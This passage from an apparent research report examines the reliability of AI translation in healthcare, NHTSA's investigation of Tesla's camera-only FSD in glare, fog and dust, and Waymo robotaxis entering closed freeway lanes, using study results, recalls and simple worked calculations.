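Good results in Spanish do not carry over to every language, because developers have far more Spanish text to train on than Somali or Armenian. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reviews two studies from 2025 that tested this. Martos and colleagues compared AI and professional translations of discharge instructions in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The AI translations were non-inferior to the professional ones only in Spanish, and only for adequacy and error severity. Brewster and colleagues tested six languages, including Arabic, Armenian, Bengali and Somali, and also found weaker results in languages with little digital text.

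The choice of tool can matter more in some languages than in others. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on instructions for four complaints, such as chest pain and a broken wrist. The tools scored about the same in Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, but in Albanian, ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.19. Copilot and Google Translate together produced five potentially harmful errors. ChatGPT-4 produced none, but four topics are too few to show that it is safe.

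If a hospital approved one translation tool for all its patients based on a trial in Spanish, speakers of rarer languages would face a higher risk. Their translations would also be the hardest to check, because qualified translators for those languages are scarce.

### Trials of live interpreting

The evidence on speech is thinner and less favourable. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages of physicians' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real appointments. An investigator read each passage aloud, including the hesitations, into Google Translate, which translated it into six languages. Trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated every version back into English without seeing the original, and a clinician judged whether the errors mattered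 without knowing which method had produced each version.

| Languages | Passages per method | Google Translate: clinically significant errors | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 84 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 28 | 14.3% | not shown |
| Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 56 | 42.9% | not shown |

One of the errors turned "sciatica" into "cyst". The gap between the app and the interpreters is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain because all 84 results for each method come from the same 14 passages, and the translation back into English could have added or hidden errors. The test also took place in early 2026, before Google added its newer live translator to the app in June.

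Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, found a much smaller gap in Spanish. They used scripted ear, nose and throat consultations to test an app that their own institution, UTHealth Houston, had developed. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of the app and of certified interpreters. On a five-point scale, the app averaged 4.70 for meaning and the interpreters 4.82, a difference within the 0.3-point margin set in advance. The app also passed on terminology and completeness but failed on clarity, and its fluency score was more than a point below the interpreters'.

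Scripted lines are easier to translate than the long, hesitant passages that Feinberg and colleagues used, which probably explains part of the difference. The average ratings also don't show how often the app made a dangerous mistake. Singh and colleagues recommend the app as a supplement where interpreters are scarce, but want an interpreter involved when the stakes are high.

Patients seem to make a similar distinction. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes a study in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated follow-up visits, some interpreted by AI and others by a human on video. They liked the AI's speed and privacy for routine matters but preferred the human for complex or upsetting conversations. The patients were watching rather than being treated, and the study measured only their preferences, not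 the error rate of either method.

Hospitals are now trying live translation in patient care. Monash Health in Melbourne, where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is testing a tool from the company Heidi in ten languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year, or about 26 times a day, and was looking for a technological alternative in July (Waterford News & Star, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*).

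By December, *Lost in translation* (Emerson, 2026), an Irish Times column, had argued that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emergency departments are a hard test because they are noisy, patients are in pain and time is short. But a conversation can appear to work even when the patient leaves with the wrong dose, so errors must be counted to support the argument. A trial could do this by recording the conversations and having bilingual clinicians review them.

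### Quality estimation and back-translation

A clinician who cannot read the translation has two ways to check it without a translator. In automatic quality estimation, a model uses the original and the translation to predict how highly a human would rate the translation. In back-translation, a machine translates the output back into the original language so that the clinician can compare it with the original.

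Back-translation would expose the reversed food instruction if the second translation were accurate, because the clinician would read "do not take with food". It could easily miss the driving error, since a machine might turn "conducción" back into "driving". It can also introduce a new mistake that makes a good translation look bad.

Mehandru and colleagues tested both checks on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each physician read 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. The researchers had picked sentences they expected to cause trouble, and bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate. The participants first decided without help, then saw the same sentences again, 35 participants with back-translations and 30 with quality estimates.

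The quality estimates came from a version of COMET that needs no human reference translation. It scores translations from −1 to 1, and the researchers converted these scores into three labels. A score above 0.101 meant that the translation was consistent with the original, a score below 0.072 meant that it missed significant parts, and a score in between meant that it kept most of the meaning. The researchers chose these cut-offs using 125 sentences that one bilingual physician had assessed.

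Quality estimates improved the physicians' decisions overall. The score counts each right decision as positive and each wrong one as negative, weighted by confidence, so 100% means always right and fully confident. With quality estimates, the score rose from 11.2% to 19.6%, mainly because the physicians became better at accepting good translations. With back-translation, it hardly changed, from 7.9% to 8.6%. But back-translation was much better at exposing the dangerous errors, as these examples show.

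| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |

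The labels explain much of the difference. COMET gave the epilepsy sentence its lowest label, and most physicians withheld the translation. It labelled both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning, and many physicians approved them. Only two of the nine translations that posed a moderate or greater risk received the lowest label.

Quality estimates make physicians less likely to withhold a good translation, and back-translation makes them less likely to hand over a harmful one. When a good translation is withheld, the patient may go home with instructions in English. Using both checks seems sensible, but the experiment did not test them together, and it covered only one language pair and one translation system.

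During a live conversation, an app could show the clinician a back-translation of each sentence before speaking the translation to the patient. That would add a pause to every turn, and the clinician would have to read carefully while attending to the patient. It would also check only what the clinician says. If the app mistranslates the patient's words into English, the clinician can't compare them with the original.

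### From interpreter to medical record

AI note-takers can copy an interpreter's errors into their notes on a consultation. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test using five scripted consultations in Spanish and English, with 20 errors planted in the human interpreter's lines. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and two commercial note-takers processed the recordings in August 2025. One copied 11 of the errors into its notes, and the other copied 12.

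Errors in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to reach the notes. The two products repeated 8 and 10 of these 10 errors, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician. In one scene, the clinician asked about bright red blood and about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter mentioned only the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools, although the interpreter had never asked about them.

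A correct note can also hide an interpreting error from anyone who reads it later. In another scene, the clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so the researchers counted this as an error that had not spread. But the patient would have left believing that six grams a day was safe, when the usual maximum is four.

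One product sometimes did better than the interpreter. For example, when the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, the product captured it from the original Spanish. A note-taker that compared the two languages and flagged disagreements could therefore act as a runtime monitor for interpreting. Neither product was designed for this, and 20 scripted errors are too few to show how reliably it would work.

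### The American rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One of its regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR), requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

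The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the requirement in 2022. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, HHS judged the error rates in existing studies too high for use in health care. That reasoning looks dated for Spanish text but still fits the results for less common languages.

The timing of the review is less clear. HHS asks in a letter for it to happen "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. In the trial with 43 translations, the physician had up to 24 hours, and a patient could have taken several doses by then. A later review can still help if someone phones the patient, but it is a weaker safeguard than a check before discharge.

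Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the rule neither clearly includes nor excludes live AI interpreting. Hospitals must still offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpreting is required. The definition of a qualified interpreter includes following interpreters' ethical principles, which is hard to apply to an app. The safest reading for a hospital is that an app can supplement a human interpreter but cannot replace the offer of one, though patients may decline that offer.

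The review requirement still appears to be in force. A federal court struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule in October 2025, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* shows that the decision concerned gender identity. The rule's text on machine translation was unchanged as of July 20, 2026. In October, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to determine discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also protects people with limited English. This change may weaken enforcement of language access generally, but the duty to have critical translations reviewed is a separate, explicit requirement that does not depend on proving unequal effects.

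### Delay, relatives and no interpreter

Human review and professional interpreters are safer than unchecked machine translation, but they are not always available in time, and going without any language help is also dangerous. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which patients who did not share a language with their clinicians had higher odds of readmission and of returning to the emergency department. Access to verified interpreting reduced the difference.

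Relatives often stand in as interpreters. They are quick to find, know the patient's history and can ask what the doctor meant. But they may lack medical vocabulary or soften bad news, and a patient may not want to discuss a pregnancy or a drug habit through a son. The federal rule allows an untrained adult to interpret only temporarily in an emergency, or when the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present. It allows a child to interpret only in an emergency. An app avoids some of these problems, but none of the trials above compared one with a relative, so they don't show which makes fewer serious errors.

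For written Spanish, the case for machine translation is already fairly strong. Brewster and colleagues found that having a person correct a machine's draft was much faster than translating by hand, and the result was at least as good. When no reviewer is available before the patient leaves, a translation from a good current model, followed by a prompt review and a phone call if needed, is probably better than instructions in English alone. This practice is much harder to defend for Somali or Burmese, where errors are more common and finding a reviewer may take days.

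In live conversation, the choice between a translation app and an interpreter depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how long the interpreter would take to arrive. An app is reasonable for asking where it hurts or explaining that a scan is running late. In an emergency, waiting could cause harm, so it makes sense to start with the app while someone calls an interpreter, who can then confirm the important answers. The federal rule already requires this confirmation when a relative has interpreted. For consent to surgery or a new prescription, it is usually worth waiting a few minutes for an interpreter.

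Hospitals that do use an app need a standard that rejects it for critical failures, even if it performs well on average. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes that clinicians list these failures in advance, any one of which can block deployment. In his hypothetical example, a Somali voice system performs well on average but fails because it misses a warning sign after an operation. The Ontario approval process for note-takers had no such rule. Hussein has not tested the proposal, and it would still need enough trials in each language to find rare failures.

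## Tesla's camera-only driving system in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It uses only cameras to detect what is ahead. Since October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. An FSD driver needs some signal that the cameras may be unreliable, just as a clinician who cannot read a translation needs some signal that it may be wrong, but the driver has only seconds to act on it.

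### From pixels to vehicles and free road

A camera sensor is a grid of pixels, each of which measures how much light reaches it. A neural network turns these measurements into patterns such as edges and textures and combines the views from several cameras. Its main outputs are a list of objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, with their positions and speeds, and a map that marks the space around the car as occupied or free. The planning software then chooses a path through the free space.

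A camera does not measure distance directly, so the network has to infer it. One clue is apparent size. If a vehicle is W metres wide and Z metres away, its width in the image is

w = f × W / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide covers 36 pixels at 50 metres and 18 pixels at 100 metres. If blur makes the 18-pixel width uncertain by two pixels either way, the car could be anywhere from 90 to about 112 metres ahead. The network has other clues, such as where the tyres meet the road and how the image changes between frames, but all of them depend on seeing edges. It also estimates the other car's speed from these changes, so poor distance estimates tend to produce poor speed estimates.

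Glare removes edges by saturating the camera's pixels. Suppose a pixel can record at most 4,095 units of light. If low sun pushes both the back of a white van and the sky behind it past that limit, both are recorded as 4,095 and the van's outline disappears. No later processing of that frame can recover it. Sunlight scattered inside the lens or by a dirty windscreen also adds haze across the rest of the image, which hides faint edges even where the pixels aren't saturated.

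In fog, water droplets scatter away some of the light coming from the vehicle ahead and scatter daylight into the camera. Contrast falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so the share remaining at distance d is about e^(−3d/V). When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. Airborne dust has much the same effect, although a dust cloud can have a sharp edge that a car reaches with little warning.

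When glare, fog or dust washes out part of an image, the network still has to produce an output for that part. It may not flag the poor visibility, and it can classify the area as having no vehicle when one is hidden there.

### Noticing and warning

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and called the camera-only approach Tesla Vision. At the same time, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company introduced a degradation detection system through a software update to new and existing cars. This runtime monitor has to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver early enough to respond.

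The first task is a classification problem, and its difficulty comes partly from how rarely the cameras are in serious trouble. Imagine 100,000 minutes of driving, of which 100 involve dangerous loss of visibility. A detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones would produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold for an alert would remove many of the false alarms, but it would also miss more of the real problems. (These numbers are invented, since Tesla's own error rates are what NHTSA is trying to obtain.)

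A monitor that relies on the same cameras as the driving software also has to detect that an image is poor from the image itself. Mud on the lens is easier to detect than thin fog, which can look like a pale sky or an empty road. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs face a related problem in the later case of a pedestrian braking system.

The second task can fail even when the first succeeds. For example, the system might recognise the glare but wait several more frames to be sure, and by the time the alert comes the car is too close to stop.

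### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031), the first stage of its investigation, on October 17, 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

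On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed that stage and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, describes this as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. The analysis covers nine crashes, still with one death and one reported injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The vehicle figure includes all Teslas in the United States on which FSD has ever been active, so it is not a count of cars known to be faulty. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

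In 2024, the suspected defect was a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026, it had narrowed to a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

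These findings are serious, but they come from crashes. Cases in which a timely alert helps the driver avoid a crash do not produce crash reports, so late alerts in nine crashes do not show that alerts are usually late. To estimate how often the system fails, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD cars enter glare, fog or dust and what happens when they do not crash.

The count of crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) identified numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation took place on November 28, 2023. Electrek's *Tesla is one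 step away from having to recall FSD* points out that Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on June 27, 2024.

The day after submitting that report, Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Tesla later judged that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is weak evidence that the update works, because the analysis is Tesla's own and an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. The analysis also implies that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

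### How much warning a driver needs

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 30 metres. The driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is wrong and reach the brake before the car begins to slow.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of this take-over delay. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but it varied widely between experiments. Many of the studies used simulators, so the average is only a rough guide to the delay on real roads. In 2018, Consumer Reports measured a Tesla Model 3 braking from 60 mph to a stop in 133 feet, after Tesla updated its brake software. That is a deceleration, a, of about 8.9 metres per second squared, which is good for a dry surface.

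If v is the speed and t is the takeover time, the distance the car needs to stop for a stationary obstacle is

vt + v²/(2a) = 30 × 2.7 + 30²/(2 × 8.9) = 81 + 51 = 132 metres

A warning would therefore have to come about 4.4 seconds before impact. The table shows what happens with less warning, assuming that the driver takes 2.7 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as possible without steering.

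| Warning before impact | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 108 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 98 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 52 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | stops with 18 m to spare |

With one second of warning, the average driver in these studies would hit the obstacle before touching the brake. Even a driver who reacted in half a second would have only 15 metres left and would hit it at about 90 km/h. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second, the gap closes at only 10 metres a second, but the driver still needs about 3.3 seconds of warning.

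Fog makes it harder to stop in time, because the stopping distance can be longer than the distance at which anything is visible. With 100 metres of visibility, a car that needs 132 metres cannot stop in time even if the system alerts the driver the moment an obstacle appears. A useful warning therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears. Alternatively, the car can slow down without waiting for the driver to react. With the same takeover time and brakes, it could stop within 100 metres from about 88 km/h, and within 50 metres from about 51 km/h. However, a car that slows sharply for a harmless patch of mist creates a risk for the one behind.

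Tesla's manuals require FSD drivers to stay attentive at all times, and an attentive driver should notice thick fog without an alert. Attentiveness helps less with glare, because a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road clearly while glare obscures a camera's view, and has no way of knowing this without an alert.

It also assumes that drivers follow the manual. In its July letter, discussed below, NHTSA concludes from the reported circumstances that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had already emailed Tesla about a feature that would recommend FSD to drivers who might be too drowsy to supervise it. She was concerned that the feature would encourage overreliance.

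### "Radar Saves Us"

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had supplied during the first stage. NHTSA asked for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind it, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. That is a guess based mostly on the document's title, which could equally belong to a proposal that Tesla's engineers tested and rejected. NHTSA, however, has the document and considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to changes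 in the degradation detection system. The case for a recall would be stronger if Tesla knew of a specific danger and a workable remedy, but the document's title can't establish either.

Several of NHTSA's other requests would help measure noticing and warning separately. To measure noticing, NHTSA asks how many correct detections, missed detections and false alarms there were for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks how many of their training examples contained fog, glare or dust. To measure warning, it asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it takes to disengage.

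NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update in which Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window may not notice the alert. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual alert alone, and a car moving at 30 metres a second travels three metres every tenth of a second. Removing the chime could make sense if most alerts were false, because drivers would find a loud alert annoying and learn to ignore it.

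Another request concerns whether each of 15 listed public statements implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Such claims are relevant to the time budget because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road in fog.

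Tesla's answers were due on August 12. On August 6, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the full list of driver alerts. Tesla had asked for six more weeks to find and compile the material. The extension did not cover the questions about the detector's errors or the reasons for removing the chime. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, so the public may never see some of the most useful answers. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027.

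### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument is that extra sensors can make a car less safe. Teslarati reported that he wrote in August 2025, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called this problem sensor contention and said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. He also claimed sensor contention was why Waymo's robotaxis, which use cameras, radar and lidar, could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel.

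The problem is real, even though the example was poor. Ordinary car radar has low resolution and can struggle to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a metal sign above the road. A car will sometimes brake unnecessarily if it treats every radar echo as an obstacle, and will sometimes fail to brake for a stopped car if it ignores echoes from stationary objects.

Suppose that, in strong glare, cameras miss 20% of stopped vehicles and radar misses 10%, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only 2% but gets the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both do, it has few false alarms but misses 28%. So adding a second sensor can make a car worse at detecting obstacles if engineers combine the two badly. They can instead vary the rule with conditions, giving the camera more weight in clear weather and less when its image has lost contrast.

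A degradation detector can also use disagreement between sensors. If radar tracks a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them is wrong, and in low sun it is probably the cameras. A camera-only car has no such independent measurement. Removing radar eliminated a possible source of confusion, but it also eliminated a way to detect that the cameras were failing.

Musk defended the camera-only system more narrowly in private than in public. In messages that Electrek's editor published, he accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla decided to remove radar, and that Tesla's existing radar added more noise than information. Tesla's engineers reportedly warned him against removing it. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, the argument about noisy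 radar may justify the 2021 decision but not the same design in 2026.

Cost is a better argument for cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that they are cheaper than lidar, and that serving the American ride-hailing market would take millions of vehicles. A cheaper system that prevents some crashes in many cars could save more lives than a better one in a few, but only if the cheaper system is safer than the driver it assists, which is disputed when visibility is poor.

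On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of camera performance that glare causes. The general idea is to give the network the sensor's raw counts instead of an image that software has processed for human eyes. This could help a good deal. For example, if the processing turns every count above 3,500 into pure white, a van at 3,700 and a sky at 3,900 look identical in the processed image but still differ in the raw data.

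Raw counts cannot distinguish the van from the sky once both reach the sensor's limit of 4,095. A shorter exposure can prevent that but loses detail in the shadows. The method does little for fog or dust, because much of the light from the vehicle never reaches the camera. Photon counting may reduce glare, one of the three hazards in the investigation, but the word "eliminates" needs evidence. NHTSA has asked for the test results, the cars and software versions that have the method, and Tesla's view on whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

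### What radar and lidar add in bad weather

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Waymo considers combining both with cameras the safest way to run robotaxis at scale, at least for now. Lidar and radar help in different conditions.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
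|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Pixels fill and edges disappear | Works by its own light, though sunlight adds noise | Almost unaffected |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Loses light on the way out and back | Almost unaffected |
| Airborne dust | Contrast falls with distance | Loses light and can detect the dust itself | Little affected |

Lidar only partly solves the problem of fog, because its light has to cross the fog twice. When visibility is 100 metres, only about 5% of the light survives the round trip to a car 50 metres away, not counting the normal weakening with distance. Car radar loses little of its signal in fog because its waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet.

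Experiments support this distinction. *L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined lidar with a newer type of radar that also measures height. In simulated fog, the combination improved a standard 3D object detection score by up to 20% over lidar alone. It also did better on recordings from real bad weather. This is good evidence that radar adds information that lidar loses, but the baseline had no cameras, so the comparison doesn't measure how much radar would add to a Tesla.

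Paek and Kong (2025) address Musk's question more directly in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*. They note that many systems combine their sensors so tightly that they depend on all of them working. This is a legitimate version of the contention argument. Their own network converts data from cameras, lidar and radar into a common form and learns how much to rely on each. It detected objects better than earlier methods on a set of Korean recordings that includes fog, rain and snow. Conflicting sensor data therefore doesn't have to make the whole system worse, at least in tests on recordings rather than on the road.

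The best-known direct comparison is much less rigorous. In a March 2025 video, the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla and a lidar-equipped car towards a child-sized dummy. The Tesla hit it in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, while the lidar car stopped both times. However, Rober used Autopilot, which is simpler than FSD, and the lidar car may have braked partly for the fog or water itself. The video shows a plausible failure, but a handful of runs can't show how often FSD would fail this way.

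A fairer test would drive the same Tesla through the same glare, fog and dust with and without a modern radar, and count both missed vehicles and unnecessary braking. Tesla may already have some of this data. NHTSA has asked for detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare for the sensors Tesla has used since 2020, a period that includes its last cars with radar. The agency has also asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change.

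## Waymo's robotaxis and closed freeway lanes

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver, so it cannot rely on warning one to take over, as a supervised Tesla does when its cameras fail. Its software has to handle almost everything, with some help from remote staff. In 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That year its cars also entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times, and they continued to do so after two software updates intended to prevent it.

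### From Phoenix to the California bar

On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a San Francisco couple's ride that month in a Waymo that sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

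Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. Its June 17 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers all 3,871 cars whose fifth-generation driving system could use freeways without a driver. None of the 13 entries had caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo owns the cars and fixes them with new software, so this kind of recall doesn't take them off the road. According to the amended filing Waymo sent to NHTSA on July 2, the company began the updates on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

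Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo released another update on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes. On November 9, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV cited two recent incidents. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entries to November 5, so they were probably among the eight. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways,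 Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing.

Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, across fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall for closed lanes still had no permanent remedy on November 30, and Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police hand signals. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according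 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the software update for this fault on November 6.

### Missing a closure and ignoring one

A car may enter a closed lane because its software does not recognise the closure, or because it recognises the closure but prioritises something else. Waymo's recall filings and the press reports on them describe both kinds of failure in several situations.

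| Situation | What the software recognised | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April | Not the closure signs | Drove past them into the construction zone |
| Lane closures in the Bay Area, May | Unclear: it missed the zone, gave other hazards priority, or both | Drove between the cones |
| Flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed but did not always stop |
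| School buses, recall of December 2025 | The bus, since the car was stopped or stopping for it | Set off again too early |
| Police directing traffic, recall of November 2026 | The officer, until something got in the way | Failed to stay stopped |

The flood case is the clearest failure to act on a detected hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting the water, so better cameras would not have helped. The school-bus fault, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is similar, because the cars responded to the bus but then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

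In Phoenix, the software failed to recognise that the ramp was closed, but it is unclear from the filing whether it missed the signs or detected them without interpreting them as closing the ramp. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone. It does not specify how many of the seven cars had each problem.

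Those cars probably detected the cones, since they passed between them without a reported collision. But a row of cones also marks a lane as closed, and software that treats each cone only as an obstacle can find a gap wide enough to drive through.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. Suppose the planning software gives each possible path a cost and chooses the cheapest. Staying in the open lane, close to some other hazard, costs 15 points. Moving into the coned-off lane costs p × C, where p is the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed and C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. If p is 0.9 and C is 10, moving over costs only 9 points, so the car enters a lane it is nearly sure is closed. Raising C to 100 makes the cost 90 and solves the problem. But if the software misreads the cones and p is 0.05, even the higher penalty gives a cost of only 5, and the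 car still goes in. (The numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated.)

### Why the first remedy did not end the problem

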